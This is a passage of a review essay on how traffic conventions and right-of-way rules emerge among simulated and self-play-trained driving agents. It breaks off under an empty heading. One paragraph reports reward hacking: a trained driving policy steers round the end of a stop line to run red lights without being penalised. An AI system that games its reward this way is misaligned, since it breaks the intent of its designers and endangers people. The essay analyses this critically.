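In Young's model, drivers know about some of other people's encounters. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau's *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions* made every encounter private, and a single norm still emerged. Drivers can therefore agree on a side without hearing about other encounters or observing the whole population.

Drivers who met only their four neighbours on the grid reached agreement sooner than drivers who could meet anyone. This surprised Mukherjee and colleagues, because small neighbourhoods might have produced local customs that took a long time to reconcile. They attribute the faster agreement to neighbours meeting each other more often and having fewer kinds of behaviour to adapt to. When they mixed three kinds of learner in one population, neighbourhood size no longer made a difference.

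Local customs can survive if groups are isolated enough. Mukherjee and colleagues report that in their earlier experiments, two populations that seldom met could develop different norms, as Young predicted for communities with little contact.

Some experiments also included drivers who never learn. A single driver who always kept right did not speed up agreement, but two or more did. With one driver who always kept right and another who always kept left, the learners still all converged on the same side in every run, choosing left and right equally often. Even the immediate neighbours of a driver who never learned did not necessarily copy it, perhaps because their other neighbours were learners.

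In *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, Hodgson and Knudsen simulate forty cars driving round a two-lane ring divided into 100 zones, with half the cars going in each direction. Before each move, a driver looks ten zones ahead and chooses the left or right lane. The choice depends on which lanes cars going the same way are using, which lanes oncoming cars are using, whether a car is immediately ahead, and the driver's own habit. The program randomly draws the weights each driver gives these factors. When two drivers collide, two new ones replace them.

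Habit builds up according to

*H*(now) = *H*(before) + *x* / (*K* + number of moves)

where *x* is 1 if the driver is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Each move counts for less than the one before, so the driver's early experience matters most.

Hodgson and Knudsen found that a convention could emerge but often did not. Habit frequently helped drivers converge on a convention or stay with it, but in some circumstances it was disruptive. A simpler tendency to follow recent inclinations helped less.

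In this model, driving on one side changes what the driver prefers. The resulting regularity is therefore partly like Bicchieri's example of tooth-brushing, which does not depend on what others do. A driver with a strong habit of keeping left may keep left for a while even among drivers who have switched to the right, and collide with one of them as a result.

### Priority rules and their competitors

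*Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) simulates games in which cars meet at a junction and the more successful strategies spread. A driver can give way to cars on the left, give way to cars on the right, always go, or always give way. Which norms are evolutionarily stable depends on the game. In one game, only giving way to the left and giving way to the right are stable. In another, the stable norm is always giving way.

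Priority rules work less well at crowded crossroads. One simulation used between 200 and 800 drivers, each of whom always went, always waited, gave way to cars on the right, or gave way to cars on the left. Up to four cars met at each crossroads. A driver received a payoff of 1 for getting through, 0 for waiting and −1 for crashing, and drivers with low payoffs copied those with higher ones. The table shows which types were left after 1,000 steps.

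| Surviving types | Runs out of 256 |
|---|---|
| One priority rule alone | 8 |
| One priority rule and drivers who always wait | 34 |
| One priority rule, drivers who always wait and drivers who always go | 166 |
| Drivers who always wait and drivers who always go | 48 |

Drivers who gave way to the right never survived together with drivers who gave way to the left. In that sense the population chose between the two rules, but everybody followed the winning rule in only 3% of runs. Priority rules did worse as junctions became more crowded, which must be partly due to the four-car deadlock, in which no car earns anything.

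The payoffs also favour aggression, because the penalty for crashing is only as large as the reward for getting through. On a real road, the harm from a crash is far greater than the benefit of getting through. The simulation gives good reason to doubt that learning or imitation always ends in a convention, but its percentages are weak evidence of how often real drivers would reach one.

### Silk, a junction with an adviser

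In *Silk*, Mashayekhi, Du and colleagues moved the problem to a road layout with continuous traffic. Two roads cross on a grid of 76 cells, and cars move one cell per time step. Departing cars share what they have learned with newcomers travelling in the same direction. A program called the intersection manager monitors the whole junction and issues laws and recommendations.

If the manager predicts that two cars will occupy the same cell, it creates a law, which no car can break. If it predicts only that cars from crossing roads will be in the middle at the same time, it recommends a norm to the cars involved. Each car learns from its payoffs whether to accept the recommendation and stop or reject it and go.

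This arrangement separates collision avoidance from priority. The laws prevent collisions whatever the cars learn, and the learning determines only who goes first.

In the first experiment, the payoffs left hardly any conflict over who should yield. When cars on the two roads met, both sides did best if the north-south cars went and the east-west cars stopped. All of the cars had learned this by step 12,500.

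In a second experiment, which Mashayekhi and colleagues call a selfish society, every car had the same payoffs, so the payoffs favoured neither road. A car that met one other car got 4 for going while the other stopped, −5 if both went, and 0 for stopping. North-south cars won priority in 502 of 1,000 runs and east-west cars in 498. Mashayekhi and colleagues say the result depended on which group happened to choose "go" more often at the beginning.

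When 10% of the east-west cars always went, chance no longer decided which road won priority. The east-west road won it in all 1,000 runs. A rough calculation shows why. If all the other cars start by choosing at random, a north-south car meets a car that goes 55% of the time instead of 50%. Its average reward for going is then −0.95, compared with −0.5 for an ordinary east-west car. North-south cars therefore learn more quickly to stop, and once they do, going is the better choice for all the east-west cars.

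The same 10% would probably not have overturned an established north-south priority. If the other 90% of east-west cars already stopped, a north-south car would earn 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 4 = 3.1 by going, so it would have no reason to change. Stubborn drivers have much more influence while a convention is forming than afterwards. Mashayekhi and colleagues point out that a designer could use such cars to steer a population towards a chosen norm, and that the manager could respond by turning an existing norm into a law.

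Sugawara's *Emergence of Norms for Social Efficiency in Partially Iterative Non-Coordinated Games* studies a similar conflict on a narrow road, where two cars approach from opposite directions and only one can pass at a time. If the drivers fail to resolve the conflict, they play again, so a bad choice also delays them. Mashayekhi and colleagues summarise his 2011 results as showing that norms emerge, but that their stability depends on the agents' characteristics, and that norms in mostly selfish populations are relatively robust. This makes sense because a selfish driver with priority has a clear reason to keep using it, whereas a driver who doesn't much mind waiting may give it up and leave the other unsure what to expect.

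### Cha, a junction without one

Silk uses a manager to tell cars which situations need a norm. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) presents Cha, a system without this manager. Each car predicts conflicts from the three cells to its left, front and right. When it meets a new kind of conflict, it creates a neutral rule that it may go in that situation. With experience, the rule shifts towards "must go" or "must not go".

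The cars learn from these payoffs, with the row car's payoff first:

| | Other car goes | Other car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | −6, −6 | 5, *u* |
| Car stops | *u*, 5 | *u*, *u* |

Here *u* is the penalty for waiting. It equals −*d*^1.1, where *d* is the number of steps the car has been delayed, but never falls below −6. It is −1 after one step and about −3.3 after three. After six steps, the penalty is as large as the one for crashing.

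After each encounter, the car updates its estimate for the action it chose, moving it a fifth of the way towards the payoff. Two unopposed crossings raise the estimate for going from 0 to 1 and then to 1.8, and a crash then lowers it to 0.24. At first, cars mostly choose at random. The probability of a random choice falls to about 50% after a car has met the same situation 14 times, and to 5% after 60. As in Silk, newcomers inherit the experience of earlier cars going in the same direction.

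With equal traffic on both roads, north-south cars learned to go and east-west cars to stop in 508 of 1,000 runs, and the reverse happened in the other 492. The number of heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin typically differs from 500 by about 16, so the split shows no sign of bias. This is good evidence that the choice of priority was arbitrary, and the opposite choice would have prevented collisions equally well.

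With 30% more traffic on the north-south road, the east-west cars learned to stop. Collisions fell sharply after about 20,000 steps, and the cars' estimates had settled by about 25,000. This rule is both stable and efficient. Average delay is lower when the quieter road yields, because a stopped car holds up the cars behind it and a busy road has more of them.

None of the cars was trying to reduce average delay. Queues on the busier road most likely made stopping worse for its cars, which gave them a stronger private reason to go. The efficient rule emerged because the cars that would cause the most delay by stopping also had the most to lose from it. If the drivers on the quiet road had been in a greater hurry, the same process might have given them priority, even if that increased total delay.

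Mashayekhi and colleagues then reversed the traffic imbalance at step 44,000, giving the east-west road 30% more cars. Priority also reversed within about 6,000 steps, compared with 25,000 for learning the first rule. Real priority rules seldom follow traffic so closely. A main road, for example, keeps its priority during a rush hour when the side road is busier. Cha's cars respond to current payoffs and not to precedent, which is convenient for traffic control but unlike the long stable periods Young expects of conventions.

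Inheriting experience also makes agreement easier. Every northbound car draws on what earlier northbound cars learned, so agreement here is closer to agreement among a few learners than among thousands of independent drivers. Drivers who learned separately, or who came from a junction with the opposite rule, would be a harder test.

### Making priority fairer

An efficient rule can leave drivers on a quiet road waiting a long time. Silk handles this with a central manager. When a car has waited too long, for example five steps, the manager stops the conflicting traffic for one step and lets the car through. Average travel time fell from 25.70 steps to 24.65 with this intervention. The average was 27.75 steps with a traffic light that responded to arriving cars, and 29.41 when the light's green time was limited.

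Cha adds something that Mashayekhi and colleagues call guilt. If car *i* has priority over car *j*, its guilt is

−*β* × max(*j*'s total cost − *i*'s total cost − *c*, 0)

The experiment used *β* = 0.5 and *c* = 4. Suppose the waiting car has built up a cost of 7 and the car with priority a cost of 1. The difference of 6 exceeds the tolerated difference, *c*, by 2, so guilt is −0.5 × 2 = −1. The car with priority still goes, but it subtracts 1 from its estimate of the value of going. After enough such encounters, this estimate falls below its estimate of the value of stopping, and the car starts to give way to others that have waited much longer than it has.

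Mashayekhi and colleagues switched guilt on at step 40,000, after the priority rule had settled, because otherwise the system might never have stabilised. By about step 51,000, north-south cars had learned to make concessions. The number of cars with the worst delay, six steps, fell from 650 to 425. Judging by the published totals, 200 of the other 225 cars now waited four steps and 25 waited five.

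The improvement was limited to a small minority of cars, since 99% waited no more than three steps with or without guilt. Cars also need to know each other's accumulated costs, which Mashayekhi and colleagues assume they can communicate. A human driver can see that someone is waiting at a side road, but usually not how long they have been there.

Overall, average travel time was 19.98 steps in Cha, 22.65 in Silk and 24.53 with responsive traffic lights. The shortest possible time was 19. The simulated cars moved one cell per step and needed no time to brake or accelerate, so these results do not show that a real junction would run faster without lights.

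### Does agreement amount to a norm?

Most of these experiments identify a norm by checking whether all the agents have started to behave the same way. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that this is insufficient, because agents may behave alike out of shared expectations, self-interest or imitation.

In their experiment, twelve language-model agents played 20 rounds of a contribution game in groups of four. In each round, an agent received 10 units and decided how many to put into a common fund, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally within the group. Each contributed unit returned only 0.4 to its contributor, so an agent earned more by keeping its money, but the group earned more if everyone contributed.

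After each round, the program privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. Muralidharan and colleagues then switched three components on or off: these questions, discussion within the group, and the use of reputation to form new groups. They ran each combination ten times with each of four small language models.

Asking the agents about their expectations raised contributions in all four models, by 0.58 to 1.39 units. The agents could see their earlier answers when making their next decision, so the questions changed the behaviour they were meant to explain. Discussion and reputation had less consistent effects when the questions were included.

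Agents came to agree more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. Both kinds of expectation helped predict what they did next. If an agent had contributed one unit less than it considered acceptable, its next contribution rose by about 0.21 units on average, compared with 0.17 if it had contributed one unit less than it considered typical. When Muralidharan and colleagues disrupted the groups, expectations recovered faster than contributions.

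Even these measurements do not quite capture Bicchieri's normative expectations, because the agents reported what they themselves thought acceptable, not what they believed others thought acceptable.

The objection has some force against the traffic experiments. Silk and Cha call their learned rules norms, and Cha labels them as obligations and prohibitions. But "must not go" means only that stopping has earned the car more reward than going. Cha's guilt is a response to unequal losses. The program does not represent disapproval by other drivers, so neither the guilt nor the car's behaviour would change if every other driver thought the car was entitled to go.

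One defence of these experiments is that right of way may be a convention, which needs neither sanctions nor normative expectations. This is a good defence for the junction game, where self-interest is enough to sustain the pattern, and Cha's even split between the two rules is what one would expect of a convention. In the contribution game, by contrast, an agent gains by breaking the pattern even when everybody else follows it, so something besides self-interest has to sustain it.

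However, a convention does need some expectations. Mukherjee and colleagues quote Lewis's condition that "everyone expects others to conform", and Bicchieri similarly requires empirical expectations. The learning methods differ in whether they form such expectations, even when they produce the same behaviour. A driver using fictitious play counts what others have done, which gives it a simple empirical expectation, and chooses the best reply. A Q-learner stores only the reward each action has brought. It waits as if it expected the other car to go, but it has no separate estimate of what the other car will do.

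A researcher could tell fictitious-play drivers from Q-learners by changing the stored information before the next encounter. If a fictitious-play driver's record showed that cars on the right had begun to stop, it would go at once. A Q-learner given the same record could not use it, and would keep waiting until its own trials showed that going now brought a higher reward. A population of fictitious-play drivers therefore satisfies Lewis's condition more clearly, although both kinds normally follow the same rule.

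Agents can also form beliefs about norms directly. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer which norms are in force from others' behaviour and comply with those norms. Three such agents, each with a different role, converged on a shared set of norms without any enforcement. This works only if the agents are motivated to comply with whatever norms they infer. In a simulated driver, that motivation would have to come from the programmer or from other drivers' honking.

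## Self-play driving simulators and the rules their drivers follow

The cars in Silk and Cha moved one cell at a time and chose only whether to go or stop. Newer simulators let a neural network control a car's acceleration, and usually its steering, on detailed road maps, and train it by self-play on years of simulated driving. Several developers report that traffic rules emerge from this training, but checking such a report requires knowing what they rewarded. A driver that stops at red lights has simply learned its reward if the designer penalises running them, whereas one that stops without such a penalty has learned that the light is useful.

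*Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) rewarded drivers for little except arriving quickly without a crash. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) presented Gigaflow, which trained on far more driving and penalised some rule-breaking. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) took a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, then tested who yields to whom.

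| | Pal and colleagues | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Sisask and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Arrival, speed, smooth driving | Arrival, progress, comfort, keeping to the lane | Arrival, progress, comfort, keeping to the lane |
| Penalties for breaking traffic rules | None | Red lights, possibly stop signs | Red lights |
| Reward for yielding | None | None | None |
| Signals that drivers observe | Traffic lights | Traffic lights, stop lines | Traffic lights, stop lines |
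| Memory | Last five time steps | None | None in the model tested for yielding |
| Order at junctions | First come, first served in 85% of cases | Not measured | Legal order in 41% of cases |

### First-come order among drivers trained as a team

In Pal and colleagues' simulator, an agent received +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for leaving the road or being in a collision with another agent, whoever was at fault. Smaller penalties discouraged jerky driving and slow progress. Each car had a simulated lidar, which measured the distance to the nearest object along each of a ring of rays, up to 50 metres away. The researchers added noise by blanking a random share of the rays at every step.

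Pal and colleagues' clearest result concerns traffic lights. Agents drove straight across a four-way junction and saw the light as one of three numbers, but nothing told them which number meant stop. After training, the researchers had to watch each policy to find out which number it treated as red. A lone agent ignored the light because there were no other cars to hit. Agents ran the light less often when they were trained in denser traffic or had noisier sensors. An agent that sees the crossing traffic clearly can find a gap and cross on red, while one that misses some of the cars does better to rely on the light. The reward did not depend on the light, so the agents' use of it emerged from training. This use also looks like a convention, because any of the three numbers could have come to mean stop.

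Lanes appeared in a similar way. With few agents, the cars circled the junction as if it were a roundabout, but with more, they kept to one side of the road. On a one-way road, the faster cars gathered on the right and the slower ones on the left, the reverse of normal practice in countries that drive on the right. Separating fast cars from slow ones helps traffic flow, but the reward does not favour the sides human drivers use.

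To test right of way, Pal and colleagues used the map of a real junction and measured how often cars left it in the order they arrived. By the end of training, the cars did so 85.25% of the time (± 8.9). However, the printed definition of a violation has the two cars reversed. Car *i* is defined as failing to respect car *j*'s right of way if *i* arrives before *j* but leaves after it. Under a first-come rule, *i* had priority and *j* should have waited.

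This slip may affect the figure. If the program counted pairs of cars, the share of pairs in the right order is the same whichever driver is blamed. If it counted drivers, as the wording of the definition suggests, the result can change a lot. Suppose four cars arrive one after another, and the first to arrive leaves last while the other three keep their order. One driver is an offender under the printed definition, but three are under the corrected one.

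Even if the 85% figure is correct, it would not show that the drivers were following a first-come rule. A car that arrives earlier is usually further ahead, so it would often leave first even if every driver only avoided collisions. Two cars in the same queue keep their order automatically. The junction also had traffic lights, and obeying them reverses the order of arrival when the earlier car has a red light and the later car has a green one. Agents kept the order more often as training went on, but they were also learning to cross without crashing. A better test would compare them with drivers that only avoid collisions.

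Pal and colleagues chose first-come order as their standard because serving equal tasks in order of arrival minimises the average wait. This holds when the junction is free, because holding back the first car would leave the junction empty for a moment. But if two cars are both waiting for a third to clear the junction, either can go next without changing the average wait, and fairness is the only reason to let the earlier one go first.

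These drivers all shared one policy, and the stated aim of training was to maximise the sum of all agents' returns. Under that aim, one car should lose 2 seconds if this saves another car 5, which is also what a prosocial driver with an SVO angle of 45° would choose. The results therefore suggest which rules suit a team with a common goal, but they do not show that drivers who each pursue their own reward would arrive at the same rules.

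### What Gigaflow rewarded and what emerged

In the self-play simulator Gigaflow, each driver pursued its own reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used reward conditioning, drawing each agent's reward weights at random, so some drove cautiously while others were likely to run red lights. An agent observed the road, the lights and stop lines, and the position, size and velocity of up to 20 nearby road users, but not their destinations or reward weights. Up to 150 agents shared a map at a time, and the policy drove 1.6 billion km in simulation in less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

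Much of the orderly driving came directly from the reward, which favoured staying in the centre of a lane and pointing in its direction, and penalised crossing a stop line at a red light. It is unclear whether the reward also penalised running stop signs, because the main text lists penalties for running "red lights or stop signs", but the appendix that defines the reward mentions only red lights. Sisask and colleagues also noticed this conflict and were unsure which version to follow.

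The results suggest that something made Gigaflow's cars stop at stop signs. CARLA, a driving simulator with standard test routes, records stop-sign violations. On three sets of routes, Gigaflow had violation rates of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.03, while the better Tartu model, which had no penalty for stop signs, had rates of 0.73, 2.13 and 0.64. A full stop on an empty road takes time and gains the driver nothing, so Gigaflow's cars probably would not have learned to make one without a penalty. The connection to CARLA might also have presented stop signs to the policy as red lights.

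Design choices also partly explain why Gigaflow's agents waited at junctions. The agents received a small penalty for every time step in which they were moving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that exempting stationary agents made them more likely to wait at lights and junctions. They also limited red lights in training to 10 seconds. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, so an agent facing a very long red light could gain by running it.

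Gigaflow's agents learned to sort out who goes first where no signal sets the order, although the reward had no explicit term for yielding. A fifth of training episodes had no working traffic lights. The agents learned to take turns merging, to get through crowded roundabouts and unsigned junctions, and to clear occasional gridlocks. In one test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge into one without lights. Early in training, only the cars turning right got through, but by the end all the cars did so reliably.

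In a long test with cautious settings, Gigaflow's cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, defined as collisions or leaving the road. This figure doesn't show which car went first. The cars could achieve it even if those on the main road always waited for those on side roads.

Gigaflow's policy probably could not follow the familiar rule that the first car to arrive at an all-way stop goes first. The policy has no memory and reacts only to the present situation, so when two cars are standing at the stop, it cannot determine which arrived first. The order has to depend on something visible at that moment, such as position or speed.

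### Sixty-three meetings in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues, at the University of Tartu, want to run their policy in a real car in Tartu. They trained it on a map with 436 km of the city's lanes, placing 32 agents at a time in a 200-metre square. The map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so they treated them all as yield signs. Drivers in the simulation could see the line but received no penalty for crossing it.

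To test whether the policy used stop lines, the researchers set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts. In each, one car was on a main road and the other was on a side road with a stop line, and they would have collided if both had kept a constant speed. The same policy drove both cars, with every reward weight at its maximum. No cars collided. The main-road car, which had legal priority, yielded in 59% of the encounters, and the side-road car yielded in the other 41%.

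These shares correspond to 37 and 26 meetings. If drivers ignored legal priority and each order were equally likely, the expected count would be about 31.5 for each, give or take 4. The result is compatible with that assumption and would be very surprising if drivers usually respected priority.

Sisask and colleagues then hid the stop lines and reran the same encounters. Only one outcome changed, in an encounter where the side-road car went first when the line was visible and yielded when it was hidden. The policy fails this test, which is close to moving the yield sign from one road to the other.

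The drivers could still see other clues to which road was the main one, such as the lane layout. If their policy had used those clues to follow the law, the side-road car would have waited in most meetings. The drivers never collided, but they followed the priority rule no more often than chance.

### How copies can agree on an order that is not the legal one

The 62 unchanged outcomes suggest that something other than the stop line consistently decides the order. The reward may help explain how. A driver earns 0.25 for each waypoint on its route, and a collision subtracts *C*(1 + 0.1*v*), where *C* is the driver's collision weight and *v* its speed in metres per second. With *C* = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, the penalty is 2, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. Going first brings the next waypoint sooner. The payoffs therefore have the same general shape as those of the junction game.

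Any difference that both drivers can see, such as speed or the presence of a stop line, may settle such a game. If the faster car happens to brake slightly more often early in training, that habit can grow into a rule, as an early chance event could among the Q-learners at a junction. Both cars run the same network and observe each other's speed, so they agree on which is faster and who goes first without any signal.

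The Tartu reward even gives the faster car a reason to brake, because the penalty for a collision rises with a driver's own speed, from 1.5 at 5 m/s to 2 at 10 m/s. Main-road cars often approach a junction faster than side-road cars. This might explain why main-road cars yielded in more than half of the meetings, although the excess over half is small enough to be due to chance.

A rule based on movement also works everywhere, because speed and distance are always available. Tartu has many junctions without signs, and Sisask and colleagues switched off all traffic lights in half of the training episodes. Drivers who relied on stop lines would have needed another method at those junctions.

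Instead of a rule based on speed, the drivers might have learned to let the larger vehicle go first or to yield to traffic from the right. Yielding to the right is the law at Tartu's unsigned junctions, but it sometimes contradicts a yield sign at others. Sorting the 63 meetings by speed, size, distance and side of approach would show whether one rule covers them all. If one does, copies of the policy follow something like a convention with each other.

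The arrangement fails when the other driver obeys the signs. If the policy keeps to its own order in the 37 meetings where the main-road car yielded, it and a law-abiding person will both try to go when the policy is driving the side-road car, and both will wait when it is driving the main-road car. The policy responds to the other car from moment to moment, so a conflict need not end in a crash, but the other car may not brake when a copy of the policy would have.

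### Stop signs, red lights and crosswalks

Sisask and colleagues also ran their policy in CARLA, where the simulator controls the other vehicles, and built further tests on the Tartu map. They sorted the violations by hand after watching recordings of them. The crosswalk and red-light results come from the same model as the 63 meetings.

| Situation | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign violations in CARLA | 117 | 62%: no other car to yield to; 24%: yielded, but stopped before or after the sign; 14%: did not stop and caused danger |
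| Red-light violations in CARLA | 110 | 84%: had already crossed the line when the light turned red; 16%: drove round the line |
| Pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk | 64 | 39%: stopped |
| Pedestrian walking across | 64 | 14%: stopped; 71%: passed behind the pedestrian; 15%: passed in front |

The stop-sign figures are shares of the violations, so they do not show how often the policy obeyed a sign. They do show that it stops if another car is coming and drives on if the road is clear, as its designers intended when they treated every stop line as a yield line. The worrying violations are the 14%, or about 16, in which the policy pulled out even though a car was coming. In the same simulator, two of the policy's 15 collisions with other vehicles happened because it did not yield at a four-way stop.

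Most of the red-light violations come from a difference in definitions. In training, a car lost points if its outline touched a red stop line. CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but is not yet fully in the junction when the light changes. In the remaining 16%, the car exploited the fact that each stop line covered only the lanes entering the junction. It moved into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and drove through on red without losing points. Researchers call this reward hacking. The policy had learned to avoid touching red lines, which usually but not always has the same result as obeying the light.

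Sisask and colleagues count passing behind a pedestrian on a crosswalk as yielding, and by this measure the policy yielded to walking pedestrians in 85% of cases. A driver who only wanted to avoid a collision would also let the pedestrian go first. The policy stopped for pedestrians still waiting at the kerb in 39% of cases. This looks more like courtesy, but it may have been caution, because some pedestrians in training stepped into the road without reacting to cars, and anyone standing beside a crosswalk might do the same.

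The policy was much more reliable in choosing the correct lane for a turn. In the 128 tests where it started in the wrong lane, it turned from that lane only once. It probably learned this indirectly from the map and the reward, because the waypoints followed legal connections between lanes and cars earned more for staying near a lane's centre. By contrast, nothing in the training supported yielding at a stop line.

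### Did the drivers really differ?

Sisask and colleagues checked whether the random reward weights had made drivers behave differently. Each driver's collision weight was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Near the end of training, 49% of collisions involved a driver with a weight below 0.1. If drivers were paired at random, about 19% of pairs would include such a driver (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). A pair with at least one such careless driver was therefore about four times as likely to collide as a pair with none.

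Collisions were most common when both drivers were careless, with such pairs making up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. When only one driver was careless, the other driver's level of care made little difference. Sisask and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what one driver can do to prevent a crash. Part of the effect may come from the simulator's design, because a collision ended the run only for drivers with a weight of 0.5 or more, so a careless driver could continue and crash again.

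The weights for leaving the road had less effect. Drivers with very low weights left the road more often, but raising the weight above about 0.25 made no further difference.

The check confirms that the population contained both careful and careless drivers. The drivers did not differ in how much they cared about right of way, because no weight applied to yielding. A careful driver in Tartu avoids crashes but is not necessarily more likely to obey the law at a stop line.

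### Why the policy ignored the stop lines

The missing penalty is the best explanation for the 63 meetings. The same model mostly stayed behind red lines, which carried a penalty, but did not respond to stop lines, which carried none. Gigaflow is the main complication, because if it really had no penalty for stop signs, its near-perfect record in CARLA must have some other cause.

That cause could be scale. The two Tartu models have about 600,000 parameters each, a tenth as many as Gigaflow, and the one in the junction tests trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. Scale may well explain why the Tartu model ran more red lights. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow modelled lights and the penalty for running them much as they did, yet its violation rates in CARLA were between 0.00 and 0.04, while the Tartu model's were between 2.20 and 3.66.

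Scale is a weaker explanation for the order at junctions. In preliminary experiments, Sisask and colleagues found that model size had little effect on what the policy could do, and the small model already got through all 63 meetings without a crash. A larger model or longer training would help the policy earn more reward, but the reward does not depend on who had legal priority.

Sisask and colleagues also conclude that their policy relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. In CARLA, it sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another was approaching. Both vehicles braked, and then neither did anything to resolve the situation. In self-play, a copy of the policy would have been driving the approaching car, and the copies may have learned to get out of such a position together.

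Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried to prevent this in Gigaflow by making some drivers unreliable. Up to 5% of agents occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random moments. The other agents could not identify them, so they had to learn to stay safe without help. The only comparable drivers the Tartu policy trained with were those with low collision weights. This may explain why it was dangerous or got stuck among unfamiliar vehicles, but not why its copies settled on an order unrelated to the law.

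A researcher could separate these explanations by retraining the policy with one change at a time and repeating the 63 meetings. Adding a penalty for failing to yield should restore the legal order if the missing reward was the cause. Training a larger model without the penalty would test whether model size matters, and adding erratic drivers would test whether the policy relies on other drivers cooperating. The penalty would be difficult to add because Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car yielded at a stop line. They suggest using recorded human driving to teach behavior they cannot write into the reward.

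### Newer simulators and the missing measurements

Two systems from Applied Intuition have since achieved high scores on driving benchmarks. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) penalises rule-breaking directly. A car loses 5 points for passing a stop line illegally and at least 3 for running a red light, and gains 1 for reaching a goal. A collision at 20 m/s loses it between 2 and 5 points, depending on the collision weight drawn for that car. A car therefore loses at least as many points for ignoring a stop sign as for crashing at that speed, and more if its collision weight is low.

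The stop-sign rule requires a car to stay below a certain speed for a set time, after which it may cross the line. Each car receives an input that shows whether it still has to stop, so the policy can follow the rule without memory. But the rule does not require the car to yield to main-road traffic, so a side-road car could stop for the full time, pull out in front of another car and incur no stop-line penalty. Even perfect compliance would therefore not show that drivers yield.

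On a benchmark of everyday driving, Wu and colleagues' policy scored 99.51 out of 100 for driving in the correct direction and 99.27 for keeping to speed limits. On a benchmark of rare and difficult situations, its score for direction fell to 88.8. Wu and colleagues do not report a compliance rate for stop signs, red lights or yielding. For stop signs, they note only that the policy respected them in sample runs.

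TerraZero also adapted to driving on the left. A policy trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, compared with 0.748 for a policy also trained on Singapore. The map shows the direction of each lane and the reward favours following it, so the policy had learned to follow the lanes rather than to keep right. Priority from the right or left is harder to adapt to, because there may be nothing on the road to show which rule applies.

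*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own way of moving and its own reward. A car's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian, so the designers rewarded extra care around people on foot. The main results measure realism, variety and planning, but not how often road users stop at signs or respect right of way. The realism score compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic, and Chang and colleagues point out that agreement with recordings does not establish that behaviour is valid. They also warn that richer right-of-way conventions may not emerge through self-play if the rewards and simulated dynamics do not capture them.

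## Simulations that mix selfish, considerate and rule-breaking drivers

In most of the experiments below, researchers choose how many drivers are selfish, considerate or reckless, then measure crashes, delays or payoffs. In self-play, by contrast, all the drivers are copies of one policy. Mixing types directly tests how one kind of driver fares among others, but sometimes the result follows from how the types are defined.

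### Considerate vehicles at a motorway merge

Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, simulated a motorway with a slip road, four autonomous vehicles and 20 human-like drivers. One vehicle on the slip road has to merge before the road ends at a barrier. No vehicle can stop, so the merging vehicle hits the barrier if it finds no gap, and almost every failed merge also counts as a crash.

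Traffic on a motorway normally has priority over traffic joining it, so an autonomous vehicle that makes room is giving up its right of way. Nothing in the reward refers to priority. Each autonomous vehicle receives

*R* = cos *φ* × own reward + sin *φ* × (sin *θ* × *A* + cos *θ* × *H*)

where *A* is the total reward of the other autonomous vehicles it can see and *H* is the total for the human-driven ones. The angle *φ* is the vehicle's SVO, and *θ* divides its concern between the two groups. At *θ* = 45° both groups count equally, and at 90° only other autonomous vehicles count. A human driver's contribution depends on things like speed and shrinks with distance. Because *A* and *H* are sums, a vehicle in dense traffic can give the others far more weight in total than it gives itself, even at *φ* = 45°.

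The reward includes a bonus of 0.5 for a successful merge, which Toghi and colleagues note has about ten times the effect of the other terms and dominates the training. If a human-like driver is merging and both angles are 45°, each autonomous vehicle receives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from the bonus. Vehicles that are selfish, or considerate only toward other autonomous vehicles, receive nothing from it.

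| Autonomous vehicles | Merge failed | Run with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the four considerate | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four considerate | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

When all four vehicles were selfish, or cared only about one another, the human-like driver failed to merge in most runs. An autonomous merging vehicle took more risks but still failed more than a third of the time among selfish vehicles.

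In one run that Toghi and colleagues describe, a considerate vehicle slowed down and moved to the left lane to open a space, and the other three accelerated to make room. After the merge, the first vehicle found a slower car ahead, so it moved back to the right and returned to its best speed. The vehicles shared what they could see but not what they planned to do, so they had learned to coordinate without agreeing on a plan.

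That coordination is the most informative result. The other results depend heavily on the set-up. Toghi and colleagues designed the merge to need all four autonomous vehicles, so the failure of a lone considerate vehicle is little evidence of how many a real merge would need. The vehicles are also rewarded when another vehicle merges, so it is unsurprising that they help.

The human-like drivers had little chance to help. They follow the IDM, which responds only to the vehicle ahead, so they do not slow down for a car that is still on the slip road. For lane changes they use MOBIL, with a politeness factor equal to the sine of an SVO angle drawn from experiments with people. The sine is never more than 1, so none of these drivers can give another driver's gain more weight than their own.

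### How much regard is best?

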